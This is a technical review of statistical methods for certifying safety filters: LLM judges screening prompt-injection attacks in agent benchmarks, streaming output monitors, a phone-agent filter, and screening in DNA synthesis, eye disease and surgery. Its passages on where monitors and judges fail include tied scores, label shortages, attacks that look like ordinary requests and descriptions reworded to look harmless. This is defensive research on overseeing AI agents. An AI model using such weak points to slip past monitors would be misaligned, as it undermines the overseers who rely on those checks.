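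The betting bound tests each possible risk R with a game in which a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, case by case, that losses will be lower than R. If the true risk is R or more, the game is fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever multiplying the money by 1/δ is at most δ. When the money grows that much, the operator can reject R. The lowest rejected R is the upper limit on the risk.

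The sources disagree on which bound is tightest. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, compared nine methods on four datasets of user requests and ranked betting first, citing a proof that it also beats Clopper–Pearson. Balaji points out that when each loss is 0 or 1, the binomial test behind Clopper–Pearson is the most powerful non-randomised test. In his data, neither betting nor Hoeffding–Bentkus gave higher coverage than Clopper–Pearson for any combination of model and score. His argument and Zhou and Wang's simulations support Bates and colleagues' advice to use the exact binomial bound (Clopper–Pearson) when losses are 0 or 1.

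Betting bounds are more useful for graded losses, which Clopper–Pearson cannot handle. Kotte compared bounds on 716 combinations of model, task, score and risk level, many with graded losses. At strict limits, the Hoeffding bound certified 51 combinations, a bound that uses the observed variance certified 72, and a betting bound certified 80.

Betting can also use data from a related task. Basu's version sets the early bets from the error rate in the related data, then gives more weight to the new cases as they come in. By default, the related data count as much as 50 new cases. The guarantee holds even if the two datasets differ, because the bets depend only on past cases and fixed numbers. With 134 labels and a joint-risk limit of 10 per cent, this method covered 18.5 per cent of requests, 5.4 times as many as fixed-sequence testing with Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding is the loosest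 bound in Zhou and Wang's comparison, so some of that gain probably comes from using a better bound rather than from the related data.

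## Held-out tests on language-model judges, monitors and verifiers

In a held-out test, researchers set the threshold on one part of a labelled dataset, the calibration set, and measure the filter's error rates on the rest. The scores come from real detectors, but the measured rates have sampling error. When the filter blocks too many safe cases, the detector may rank cases poorly or the calibration set may be too small. These causes need different remedies, and researchers can't tell them apart from a held-out result alone.

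### Seventeen labelled attacks cannot certify a 5 per cent miss rate

Ray tested 23 judges on AgentDojo with very small calibration sets. Each judge received one instruction at a time and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the instruction was to break a safety, security, privacy, authorisation or financial policy. Ray then set each judge's threshold on a random half of the 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 500 random splits.

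Each half contains 17 or 18 attacks, fewer than the 19 that conformal risk control requires for a 5 per cent limit. The rule sets the threshold at the k-th lowest attack score, where k is (n + 1)α rounded down, n is the number of attacks and α is the limit. With at most 18 attacks, (n + 1)α is at most 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, so k is zero. The filter then blocks everything, even if the judge has a perfect AUC, and all 23 filters did so.

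The operator needs to set aside half of the attacks only to test the filter. Calibrating on all 35 would give 36 × 0.05 = 1.8, which rounds down to k = 1, so the threshold would be the lowest attack score. The filter would then allow any user task that scored below every attack, but no attacks would be left to check its miss rate.

At α = 10 per cent, k is 1 for both halves. Gemma-2-9B, Ray's reference judge (AUC 0.813), then missed 1.0 per cent of attacks and blocked 78 per cent of user tasks. The 95 per cent interval for the false-block rate, widened to hold for all judges and risk levels at once, is 66 to 90 per cent.

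A miss rate of 1 per cent is much lower than the operator asked for. Part of the difference comes from rounding 1.8 or 1.9 down to 1, which would lower the expected miss rate to about 5.4 per cent if all scores were different. The rest probably comes from ties, because the judge's scores are whole numbers and the filter blocks every case that scores exactly at the threshold. If four or five attacks shared the lowest score, the average miss rate would be about 1 per cent, because the filter would miss them only when all of them fell in the test half.

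At α = 20 per cent, the same judge missed 13.8 per cent of attacks. That is within the limit, but the upper confidence bound is 26.4 per cent, so the test cannot confirm that the limit holds. Ray tried four risk levels on each of the 23 judges. Of the 92 resulting filters, 24 blocked everything, 26 had an upper bound within their limit, and 42 had a measured miss rate within the limit but an upper bound above it. The guarantee follows from exchangeability and does not depend on these bounds. But with so few attacks, a held-out test can do little to show whether exchangeability was a reasonable assumption.

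The dataset is also too small to rank the judges. None was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, and only Llama-3.1-8B was significantly worse, under just one of two corrections for multiple comparisons. Ray estimates that detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC would require about 270 to 2,000 items, depending on the pair of judges.

### Judges that give many cases the same score

Ray repeated the exercise with fewer judges on two other public datasets. InjecAgent supplied 62 attacker instructions and 17 ordinary ones, and AgentHarm supplied 176 harmful and 176 benign tasks. The next table gives the false-block rates when the limit on the miss rate is 10 per cent.

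| Judge | InjecAgent: AUC | InjecAgent: false-block rate | AgentHarm: AUC | AgentHarm: false-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 79% | 0.58 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.86 | 37% | 0.69 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 94% | 0.86 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.91 | 46% | 0.93 | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.92 | 56% | 0.88 | 42% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.92 | 25% | 0.85 | 78% |
| Command A | 0.92 | 54% | 0.94 | 38% |

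The InjecAgent false-block rate is based on only 17 ordinary instructions, so each one changes it by about 6 percentage points, and small differences in that column are not meaningful. But Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B have nearly the same AUC on InjecAgent, while one blocks 94 per cent of ordinary instructions and the other 25 per cent. On AgentHarm, Llama-3.3-70B blocks more benign tasks than Qwen2.5-3B, even though Qwen2.5-3B has a much lower AUC.

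Tied scores explain at least some of this. On AgentHarm, four of the seven judges in the table had the same average error rates at a 20 per cent limit as at a 10 per cent limit. Llama-3.3-70B missed 3 per cent of harmful tasks and blocked 78 per cent of benign ones at both levels. The next available threshold would apparently have let through too many harmful tasks at once, so the filter could not use the extra allowance. Gurram found the same problem in document extraction, and a larger calibration set does not solve it. The operator needs finer scores, for instance from the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible rating, or a rule that blocks a random share of the cases tied at the threshold.

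A detector that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" is the extreme case. Llama Guard 3, a published classifier for harmful content, flagged 54 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks and 10 per cent of the user tasks. With two possible scores, the operator can block either the flagged cases or every case. Blocking only the flagged cases misses 46 per cent of attacks, so a filter whose miss rate must be well below that has to block everything. Ray attributes the weak result to the classifier's training, which focused on harmful content, whereas an AgentDojo attack may be an innocent-looking request that the user never made.

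Better ranking helps when the scores are fine-grained enough. Ray also wrote 60 tool calls by category, including policy violations and destructive actions, and calibrated on roughly 15 violations at a time. At a 10 per cent limit, the false-block rate was 100 per cent for a judge with an AUC of 0.53, 58 per cent for one with 0.92 and 3 per cent for one with 0.98. At a 5 per cent limit, every judge blocked everything, including one with an AUC of 0.998.

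### What the judge can see

AgentDojo labels instructions by their source, so user tasks count as safe and attack goals as unsafe. The judge receives only the text, however, and some attack goals read like ordinary requests. When Ray compared judges from seven vendors, the judges agreed with one another more than with these labels. The judges may share the same errors, or the labels may depend on information that the text doesn't contain. In the second case, rewriting the prompt would not lower the false-block rate.

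Ray tested how much it helps a judge to know the source of an instruction, using 123 pairs of tool calls. Both members of a pair had the same call and the same text, but in one the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from the output of a tool, which has no authority to give instructions. A judge that saw only the call would rank the unauthorised member higher in half of the pairs by chance. With the source included, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised member the higher score in 96.7 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 56.1 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 50 per cent for a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

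These figures suggest that telling the judge where an instruction came from could lower the false-block rate by more than replacing one judge with another. They are not AUCs for a deployed filter, because comparing two versions of the same call removes all the differences between calls that a single threshold would have to handle.

Combining judges helped much less. The best of the three judges had an AUC of 0.814 on its own. Averaging the Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B scores gave 0.828, and adding the third judge raised it to 0.839. In the equal-spread model, two independent judges as good as the best one would reach about 0.90. An AUC of 0.828 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8 between the two judges' scores within the safe and unsafe groups, so the judges mostly make the same mistakes.

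An operator can also keep the threshold fixed and certify the wording of a judge's prompt, as *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* does.

### Verifying answers to maths problems

Balaji tested several scores with the same labels, so they can be compared. Seven open models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, answered problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with known answers. Their error rates ranged from 9 to 67 per cent. For each model, Balaji used 30 per cent of the problems to train the scores, 40 per cent (67 to 158 problems) to calibrate the threshold and 30 per cent to test it. The certified quantity is selective risk, and a wrong answer counts as unsafe.

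One score used the token probabilities of the written solution. Two others tracked how the model's intermediate activations, decoded into words, changed from step to step, and a fourth used the geometry of the written text. A person can inspect the features behind these four scores, but not those behind the fifth, which was a linear probe on the activations themselves.

The table compares the probe with token probabilities when the Clopper–Pearson procedure corrects for up to 20 thresholds at δ = 10 per cent. The limit is three quarters of each model's error rate. Coverage is the average over 1,000 random splits of the data, with block-all counted as zero.

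| Model | Calibration problems | Error rate | AUC: probe | AUC: token probabilities | Coverage: probe | Coverage: token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 158 | 64% | 0.81 | 0.70 | 6% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 154 | 16% | 0.82 | 0.73 | 39% | 11% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67 | 34% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 9% | 10% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78 | 21% | 0.76 | 0.66 | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 22% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 3% | 1% |
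| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 10% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 8% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 9% | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The error rates in the table are the training-data estimates that Balaji used to set the limits. At an absolute limit of 5 per cent, every score had coverage below 0.1 per cent on every model, because certification requires at least 104 allowed answers and most of these calibration sets are smaller than that.

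Balaji also set the limit equal to the error rate. Such a certificate is vacuous, but more calibration sets pass and the scores are easier to compare. At this limit, the probe covered 1.8 times as many answers as token probabilities and 3.3 times as many as one of the decoded-activation scores, averaged over the models. At the stricter limit in the table, the ratios were 3.1 and 8.5.

This advantage could come from information that the other scores lack, or from better use of the same information. To test this, Balaji predicted the probe's score from 119 readable features. The prediction had an average AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.75 for the probe. After the prediction was subtracted, the rest of the probe's score still had an AUC of 0.66, so the probe contains information that a linear combination of those features cannot reproduce. A non-linear combination might reproduce more of it. The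 readable scores might also improve with more training data, since the training set for the most accurate model contained only 4 to 12 wrong solutions.

Across the seven models, coverage rose with the AUC of the score (rank correlation 0.79 for both the probe and token probabilities) and had no significant relationship with the model's accuracy. This matters for planning because an operator might expect a more accurate model to be easier to certify. But there were only seven models, and the two with the best probes also had the largest calibration sets, so the correlation probably also reflects differences in calibration set size.

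A more accurate model can be harder to certify because it produces fewer wrong answers for calibration. Balaji shows this with conformal selection, a method that compares each new answer with the wrong answers in the calibration set and limits the expected share of wrong answers among those it allows. With 25 wrong calibration answers and a limit of 10 per cent, the method must allow either at least 38.5 per cent of the new answers or none. On the GSM8K data, with the limit equal to the error rate, it allowed nothing in 74 per cent of trials on average. It worked regularly only for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which had about 108 wrong answers in its calibration set. Qwen3-8B had six or seven, and the method would have had to allow more answers than the test set contained.

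The certificate also depends on how the operator allocates the failure probability. FS-floor, which tests thresholds in a fixed order from a point where certification is feasible, raised coverage, averaged across models and three of the scores, from 5 to 16 per cent at the limit used in the table. The share of calibration sets that produced a certificate rose from 10 to 28 per cent, so most still led to block-all.

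All these results come from one type of task, one prompt format and models of at most 8 billion parameters. GSM8K also has free and exact labels. Balaji limited the number of problems to imitate tasks in which an expert has to grade each answer.

### Raising an alarm while a model is writing

A filter that waits for the complete answer cannot stop a harmful one halfway. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested monitors that score the output after each step and raise an alarm as soon as one score reaches a threshold. For calibration, each output then has a single score, the highest that any of its steps received. An alarm corresponds to a block, and the loss is monotone, so the standard rules apply. (The paper's scores rise with safety, so the direction is reversed here.)

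In the main experiments, Schirmer and colleagues limited the false-block rate and measured how many unsafe outputs the monitor caught. The mathematics is the same as for limiting the miss rate, but with safe and unsafe outputs swapped. A weak score then makes the monitor miss more unsafe outputs, while the false-block rate stays at its limit.

They compared two ways of setting a single threshold, conformal risk control and the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, with a more elaborate method, e-valuator (Sadhuka et al., 2025). For each step, e-valuator trains a classifier on all the scores so far and estimates how many times more likely those scores are for a wrong output than for a correct one. It raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α. If the ratio were exact, the probability that a correct output ever triggers an alarm would be at most α. A second version uses further labelled examples to set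 the alarm level, which gives a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets.

The first dataset was MATH, a collection of harder maths problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90 per cent of them and Mistral-7B 26 per cent. A separate model, trained to check reasoning step by step, provided the scores. The single-threshold monitors kept false alarms within their limits for both models. E-valuator did too, except that its first version exceeded the 5 and 10 per cent limits on Mistral's solutions. Its guarantee requires the exact ratio, but the method only estimates it, and the estimate may be poor when only a quarter of the solutions are correct.

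The e-valuator monitors caught somewhat more wrong solutions overall, though the second version and the Hoeffding–Bentkus threshold were about equal. The single-threshold monitors raised the alarm earlier, after about half of the solution on average, which saves computation and exposes the user to less of a bad output. The operator therefore loses little by using a single threshold, which needs no density estimates that could be wrong. However, because the same threshold applies at every step, a long correct solution gives the checker more chances to produce a high score by accident, so the monitor probably stops long answers too often.

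The quality of the score made more difference than the choice of method. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the checking model with the lowest token probability in each step, which takes almost no computation. At a false-block limit of about 30 per cent on Mistral's solutions, monitors using the checking model caught over 90 per cent of the wrong solutions, while those using token probabilities caught about 50 per cent.

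The contrast was similar on harmful text. On FineHarm, a dataset of harmful and harmless responses, a small model trained on the same dataset caught nearly all of the harmful ones. On conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers, the general-purpose Llama Guard caught fewer than 80 per cent, even at lenient limits. These two tests used different datasets as well as different detectors, so only the MATH comparison isolates the effect of the score.

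In another experiment on MATH, Schirmer and colleagues limited the miss rate instead. The monitors again stayed within the limit, but the false-block rate was high when the limit was strict, and higher for Claude than for Mistral. The paper links this difference to Claude's larger share of correct solutions, but the false-block rate is measured only among correct solutions, so having more of them does not raise it directly. Two other explanations seem more likely. Claude's mistakes may be harder to spot, and there are fewer of them to calibrate on. To find the 19 wrong solutions that a 5 per cent limit requires, an operator would have to grade about 190 of Claude's solutions but only about 26 of Mistral's. The paper does not give the size of its calibration set, so readers cannot tell how much each factor contributes.

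### Does the limit for the phone agent bind?

CORA, the safety filter for phone agents by Feng and colleagues, has the largest calibration set among these tests, with 1,075 proposed actions. It certifies joint risk at a limit of 5 per cent. The rule permits up to 52 harmful allowed actions, because (52 + 1)/1,076 is just below 5 per cent. The added 1 accounts for the next case and contributes less than 0.1 percentage points, so a shortage of labels has hardly any effect.

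Since the limit is on joint risk, it restricts the filter only if more than 52 of the 1,075 actions are harmful. Otherwise the rule would select the highest threshold and allow everything. One of the paper's experiments indicates that more than 52 were harmful. CORA normally freezes the user's original goal so that text on the screen cannot change it. When Feng and colleagues switched this feature off, conformal risk control selected a much stricter threshold to stay within the limit. This would have been unnecessary if the harm rate without any filter had already been low enough.

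Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 150 harmful tasks that people had written separately from the calibration data. The harm rate was 3.58 per cent for the unguarded AutoGLM agent and 4.37 per cent with CORA, both below the 5 per cent limit. On an equal mixture of these tasks and 150 benign ones, the rates were 1.79 and 2.19 per cent. The tests give no evidence that the calibrated threshold reduced harm, because the agent stayed below the limit without it.

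A filter that only removes actions from a fixed list cannot increase joint risk. For the harm rate to rise, either CORA must have changed which actions the agent proposed, or the two rates must have different denominators. The first explanation is plausible, because an agent that CORA tells to reconsider continues with the task and so has more opportunities to do harm than one that gives up early. GPT-5, which Feng and colleagues describe as very cautious, had a harm rate of only 0.40 per cent but also the lowest score for handling tasks correctly, 37.5 per cent. CORA scored 79.8 per cent, compared with 44.4 per cent for AutoGLM alone. CORA therefore looks useful as a complete system, but its advantage cannot be credited to the certificate.

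CORA intervened unnecessarily in 19.23 per cent of the relevant cases among the harmful tasks and in 0.42 per cent among the benign ones. The first figure equals 5 out of 26, and the rates for most of the other systems are also multiples of 1/26. If the sample was only 26 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 7 to 39 per cent.

The false-alarm rate was much higher on MobileRisk, a public benchmark for phone agents, where CORA flagged 76 per cent of unsafe cases and 54 per cent of safe ones. In the equal-spread model, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67. Calibrating on more of the same data would not help, because either the detector ranks these cases poorly or they differ too much from the ones it learned from.

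### A detector that needs labels only for its threshold

Training a detector usually takes labels that the operator could otherwise use for calibration. In *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that leaves most of those labels available. They study models that receive an image and a phrase such as "the cup on the left" and write the coordinates of a box around the object. The box may be too loose or surround the wrong object. The second error matters more if a robot is about to grasp the object.

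A linear map reads a rough box from the model's internal state just before the model writes the coordinates. The detector compares this box with the written one, and a large disagreement suggests an error. The map learns from the model's own answers, so nobody has to mark the correct boxes. A second component, also trained without labels, predicts how much the answer would change if the image shifted slightly or the model answered again. The researchers used labelled data from two models to choose the weight of the disagreement score, then kept that weight fixed for all other models.

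Cui and colleagues note that a guaranteed threshold still requires labelled items. But the operator can use all of them for calibration, and the detector cannot have overfitted to them because it was built without labels. Balaji, by comparison, used 30 per cent of the problems for training.

The test covered six models and 1,200 images with phrases. A person who reviews the fifth of answers with the highest detector scores would find 52 per cent of all errors. For a model that draws a wrong box in 13.5 per cent of cases, which is typical of three of the models, this review would remove about half of the errors and leave a selective risk of about 8 per cent among the other four fifths of answers.

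An operator with 400 labelled items could try to certify this filter at a limit of 10 per cent. With one threshold fixed in advance and δ = 10 per cent, the exact binomial test would pass if at most 24 of the 320 allowed items were wrong. About 26 errors are expected, so the test would pass in about 40 per cent of calibration sets. With 1,000 labels, it would pass in about 70 per cent. Conformal risk control could work with fewer labels if the operator accepted a limit on joint risk in expectation.

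How much the disagreement score helps depends on which errors the operator labels as unsafe. When only boxes around the wrong object counted, adding the score to the other component raised the share of errors caught from 50.5 to 60.7 per cent at the same amount of review. When every error counted, including imprecise boxes, the share rose only from 51.8 to 52.4 per cent.

### How much of the price more labels would remove

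The equal-spread model gives a rough way to separate the two causes. It predicts how a filter with the same AUC would perform with unlimited labels and no tied scores. If the real filter performs worse than predicted, the gap comes from the size of the calibration set, coarse scores or a poor fit of the equal-spread model.

For Gemma-2-9B on AgentDojo, the model predicts that a filter must block 65 per cent of user tasks to keep its miss rate to 5 per cent. The real filter blocked all of them, and the extra 35 points come from having only 17 or 18 attacks. At a 10 per cent limit, the prediction is 51 per cent and the real figure 78 per cent. Most of the blocking at both limits is therefore due to the score, and even with thousands of attacks, the filter would still block at least half of user tasks. For Llama-3.3-70B on AgentHarm, the model predicts that the filter should block about 43 per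 cent of benign tasks at a 10 per cent limit, but it blocked 78 per cent. That excess probably comes mainly from tied scores.

The results for maths answers are very different. The next table compares Balaji's results for Qwen3.5-4B, which makes mistakes on 16 per cent of problems, with the coverage predicted for unlimited labels.

| Score | AUC | Limit on selective risk | Coverage with 154 labels | Predicted coverage with unlimited labels |
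|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.82 | 12% | 39% | 92% |
| Token probabilities | 0.73 | 12% | 11% | 85% |
| Probe | 0.82 | 8% | 5% | 77% |
| Token probabilities | 0.73 | 8% | 0.5% | 56% |

At the 12 per cent limit, the choice of score would hardly matter with unlimited labels, but with 154 labels the probe covers more than three times as many answers as the weaker score. The better score allows fewer wrong answers through, so the true risk is further below the limit and a small sample is more likely to show that it is. An operator who is short of labels therefore has more reason to obtain a better score, even though labels are the main constraint. Collecting more labels would also work, and for Qwen3-8B it is probably the only practical remedy. The model predicts 77 per cent coverage with Qwen3-8B's probe at a limit of three quarters of Qwen3-8B's error rate, but the actual coverage was 0.4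 per cent.

The type of risk accounts for much of the difference between the judges and the maths verifiers. Ray's limit on the miss rate requires the filter to catch at least 90 per cent of the attacks. For Qwen3.5-4B, the filter only has to reduce selective risk from 16 to 12 per cent. In the equal-spread model, the filter with the probe would do this while still missing almost 70 per cent of the wrong answers. A modest score is therefore enough to meet the 12 per cent limit, provided there are enough labels to prove that the filter meets it.

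Schirmer and colleagues compared a checking model with token probabilities, using the same labels and method for both scores, so the whole difference in results comes from the scores. If the equal-spread model holds, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of wrong solutions at a false-block rate of 30 per cent has an AUC of about 0.90, and one that catches 50 per cent at the same rate has an AUC of about 0.64. The token-probability monitor, which caught 50 per cent, would have to block about 78 per cent of correct solutions to catch 90 per cent of wrong ones.

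## Held-out tests in DNA screening, medicine and robotics

A script can grade a maths answer against a key, but in most fields labels are harder to get. The harm is often too rare to count. Xiang and colleagues, whose software checks video of gallbladder surgery, point out that no dataset of this kind records the bile duct injuries that the check should help to prevent. Researchers therefore label a proxy for the harm, and they often need experts to do it.

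| Field | Harm | What the label records | Cases for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis | someone builds a dangerous protein | a database keyword for toxins | 51 to 58 toxins |
| Gallbladder surgery | the surgeon injures the bile duct | the majority view of three experts | 495 insufficient videos, 135 of them disputed |
| Eye screening | a disease goes untreated | whether a model's diagnosis agrees with two specialists | 384 photographs, safe and unsafe |
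| Robot navigation | the robot hits something | contact in a simulation | 598 hazardous actions |

### Toxins without known relatives

Companies that make DNA to order search each requested sequence for similarity to known hazards. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) tested how well a simple search of this kind detects toxins from families missing from the reference list. The sample contained 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from a public database. For each of ten toxin families, the test set contained all of that family's toxins and twice as many harmless proteins. The study used 70 per cent of the remaining proteins for training and 30 per cent for calibration. Blocking an order meant sending it to a human reviewer. With a 5 per cent limit on the miss rate, conformal risk control allows one miss among the 51 to 58 toxins in each calibration set, so the threshold is the second-lowest toxin score.

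The first detector scored each protein by its similarity to the closest toxin in the training data, and the resulting filter blocked every harmless protein in all ten tests. A toxin without close relatives in the training data looks no more like a known toxin than a harmless protein does. Once two calibration toxins have the lowest possible score, the threshold drops to that score and the filter blocks everything. Random scores without ties would do slightly better, blocking about 96 per cent of harmless proteins.

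The cause of this result must lie in the calibration toxins, which come from the other families, because the held-out family plays no part in setting the threshold. Hasan instead presents the result as a failure on unseen families. Of the 200 toxins, 62 fall outside the ten large families, so some calibration toxins probably had no relative in the training data. If so, the filter would block every harmless order even if all new hazards came from familiar families. With a longer reference list, more calibration toxins would have relatives and the threshold could rise. But the filter might then miss toxins from a new family, because the calibration set would contain few toxins like them.

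Hasan added two signals that use the protein's database entry, which gives its name, organism, keywords and function. The first is the average of the middle three of five language models' ratings of the hazard described in the entry. The second measures how close the entry's text is to descriptions of known toxins. A logistic regression combines the signals with no negative weights, so a higher value of any signal never lowers the combined score. The table shows averages over the ten families.

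| Signals | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to known toxins | 0% | 100% |
| Language-model panel | 0% | 1.75% |
| Closeness of the text to toxin descriptions | 0.45% | 6.85% |
| Panel and text | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 0.5% |

Combining all three signals lowers the false-block rate from 100 to 0.5 per cent, but the filter does slightly better without the similarity score. The next table gives the results for all three signals by family.

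| Held-out family | Calibration toxins | Test toxins missed | Harmless proteins blocked | Hasan's ceiling on the expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit vipers | 51 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 58 | 24% |
| Cone snails | 53 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 44 | 35% |
| Buthid scorpions | 53 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 42 | 28% |
| Tarantulas | 56 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 26 | 41% |
| Sea snakes and relatives | 56 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 22 | 25% |
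| Sea anemones | 57 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 20 | 48% |
| Cobras and relatives | 57 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 28% |
| True vipers | 57 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 18 | 46% |
| Recluse spiders and relatives | 57 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 16 | 42% |
| Wolf spiders | 58 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 49% |

These results are weak evidence about any single family. If a filter misses none of five wolf-spider toxins, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Pooling all 138 test toxins lowers that limit to about 2 per cent, if the tests are treated as independent.

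The ceilings in the last column are much higher than 5 per cent because a new family breaks exchangeability. Hasan adds to α an estimate of the total variation distance between the calibration and test scores, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. The estimates, made from histograms, range from 0.19 to 0.44. Hasan acknowledges that they are not upper bounds, so the ceilings are not certificates. Sampling noise probably also inflates the ceilings, because each family has so few test toxins.

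The good results may also be partly due to how the labels were defined. Hasan defines a toxin as a protein whose database entry carries the keyword for toxins, and both added signals use the entry's keywords. The paper does not describe removing this keyword, so the detector may have had access to the label. A newly designed protein would have no such entry. A customer who wrote the description could also word it to look harmless, an attack that Hasan leaves out of scope.

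Hasan concludes that calibration data, rather than algorithms, limit certified DNA screening. With about 55 toxins, conformal risk control cannot certify a miss rate below roughly 1.8 per cent. Certifying 0.1 per cent requires 999 toxins. The full database has about 6,000 reviewed toxins, which would leave some 1,800 for calibration, enough for orders that resemble the database. But for a new family, lowering α from 5 to 0.1 per cent reduces the ceiling by only 4.9 percentage points, and more labels from known families may not reduce the rest.

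Rarity also affects the review workload. A third of Hasan's sample is toxic, while hazardous orders make up far less than 1 per cent of real orders. If one order in 10,000 is hazardous, a false-block rate of 0.5 per cent sends about 50 harmless orders to review for each hazardous one. Existing systems are hard to compare because providers do not publish their procedures. EBRC's project *Enabling Quality, Measurable Synthetic DNA Sequence Screening* aims to improve tests of screening systems because providers lack tools to evaluate their own.

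### When extra evidence lets more cases through

Extra signals also helped in eye screening, but how much they helped depended on how good the original score was. *RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that decides whether a model's diagnosis of a retinal photograph can stand without review, and refers the cases it blocks to an ophthalmologist. A diagnosis is unsafe if the model wrongly calls the eye normal or abnormal, or misses at least one disease. The main model's diagnoses were unsafe for 35.8 per cent of the 640 test photographs.

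The simplest score is the model's own confidence. RetinaGuard instead trains a separate predictor of unsafe diagnoses, using image quality and how much the model's output varies over 20 randomised runs. If the benefit is likely to justify the computation, it also runs a second model and records any disagreement. Sulman and colleagues calibrated every score with conformal risk control at a joint risk of 5 per cent, then repeated the analysis with a less accurate version of the main model.

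| Score | Coverage | Joint risk in the test | Selective risk in the test | Coverage with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 33.1% | 5.3% | 16% | 10.3% |
| Calibrated uncertainty | 38.4% | 7.8% | 20% | 28.0% |
| RetinaGuard | 37.7% | 5.5% | 15% | 37.0% |

The guarantee limits only the average risk over calibration sets and new cases, so RetinaGuard's joint risk of 5.5 per cent does not contradict it. With 384 calibration and 640 test photographs, chance alone typically moves the measured risk by about 1.4 percentage points. Over repeated random splits, the risk averaged 4.9 per cent, and in one split in ten it was above 6.9 per cent. Calibrated uncertainty had a risk well above the limit in this test, so its apparent lead in the number of cases allowed overstates how well it performs.

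With the main model, RetinaGuard allowed 4.6 percentage points more of the 640 photographs than lowest confidence did, a difference of about 29. When both scores had to refer the same number of cases, RetinaGuard caught more unsafe diagnoses at all six referral rates, but the difference was statistically significant at only one. With the weaker model, coverage rose from 10.3 to 37.0 per cent. The second model helps when it is right about cases that the first gets wrong with confidence. This was uncommon with the main model, since both models were wrong on 160 of the 229 unsafe cases and the first model's uncertainty already provided most of the information the second could add.

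About one in seven of the diagnoses that RetinaGuard allowed was unsafe, a selective risk much higher than the 5 per cent limit on joint risk. Sulman and colleagues also certified selective risk directly with *Learn then Test*, and obtained a limit of 20 per cent at a coverage of 44.8 per cent.

The filter did worse on photographs from another population, taken with different cameras. It referred 87.4 per cent of them, yet its joint risk was 6.8 per cent, so more than half of the diagnoses it allowed were unsafe. Some of these errors may come from the labels, which the researchers derived from diagnostic keywords.

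### An average limit and the cases experts dispute

In gallbladder surgery, a miss is an insufficient view that the software confirms. A limit on misses that holds on average can still fail for the disputed videos, an important group that the panel judged insufficient although one expert disagreed.

The data are 1,000 videos of the 90 seconds before the first clip, from 54 institutions in 24 countries. A detector scores every second, and the software confirms once the scores have stayed on the safe side of the threshold for three seconds. Xiang and colleagues used 700 videos to train the detector and set two thresholds. The standard one uses conformal risk control with a limit of 10 per cent on the miss rate for all insufficient videos. The certified one must pass a binomial test at δ = 10 per cent for each of nine risks:

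- the miss rate over all insufficient videos;
- the miss rate for disputed videos;
- the miss rates for six groups defined by equipment vendor or country;
- the share of sufficient videos that the software confirms before the experts could see the required view.

δ needs no correction for the nine tests, because a threshold has to pass all of them. A threshold that breaks any limit has at most a 10 per cent chance of passing the test for that limit, and so at most a 10 per cent chance of passing all nine.

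The remaining 300 videos were reserved for a single test. The researchers first froze the protocol, code, models and thresholds, and recorded digital fingerprints of the files so that later changes could be detected. They then scored the videos and saved the scores before downloading the labels. No outside party timestamped the frozen files, but this procedure still gives stronger protection against choosing a flattering analysis than most studies offer.

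| Result on the 300 test videos | Standard threshold | Certified threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, all insufficient videos | 25 of 238 (10.5%) | 7 of 238 (2.9%) |
| Miss rate, disputed videos | 8 of 39 (21%) | 2 of 39 (5%) |
| Miss rate, other insufficient videos | 17 of 199 (8.5%) | 5 of 199 (2.5%) |
| Sufficient videos confirmed | 29 of 62 (47%) | 8 of 62 (13%) |
| Confirmations per 100 videos | 18.0 | 5.0 |
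| Selective risk | 25 of 54 (46%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The standard threshold came close to its 10 per cent limit overall but missed disputed videos at twice that rate. The limit allows about 24 misses among 238 insufficient videos, whichever videos they are. The threshold misses those with the safest-looking scores, which are often the disputed ones. With only 39 disputed videos, the 95 per cent interval for their miss rate runs from 9 to 37 per cent. However, the rate was also 21 per cent among the 135 disputed videos used for development.

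Guarding against an unlucky calibration set does not solve this. On the development videos, a binomial bound on the overall miss rate lowered the miss rate on disputed videos only from 21 to 18 per cent. Counting each disputed miss 5 or 11 times as heavily in a single average still left that rate at 16 to 19 per cent. The disputed videos needed their own limit, but adding it cut the share of sufficient development videos confirmed in time from 33 to 11 per cent.

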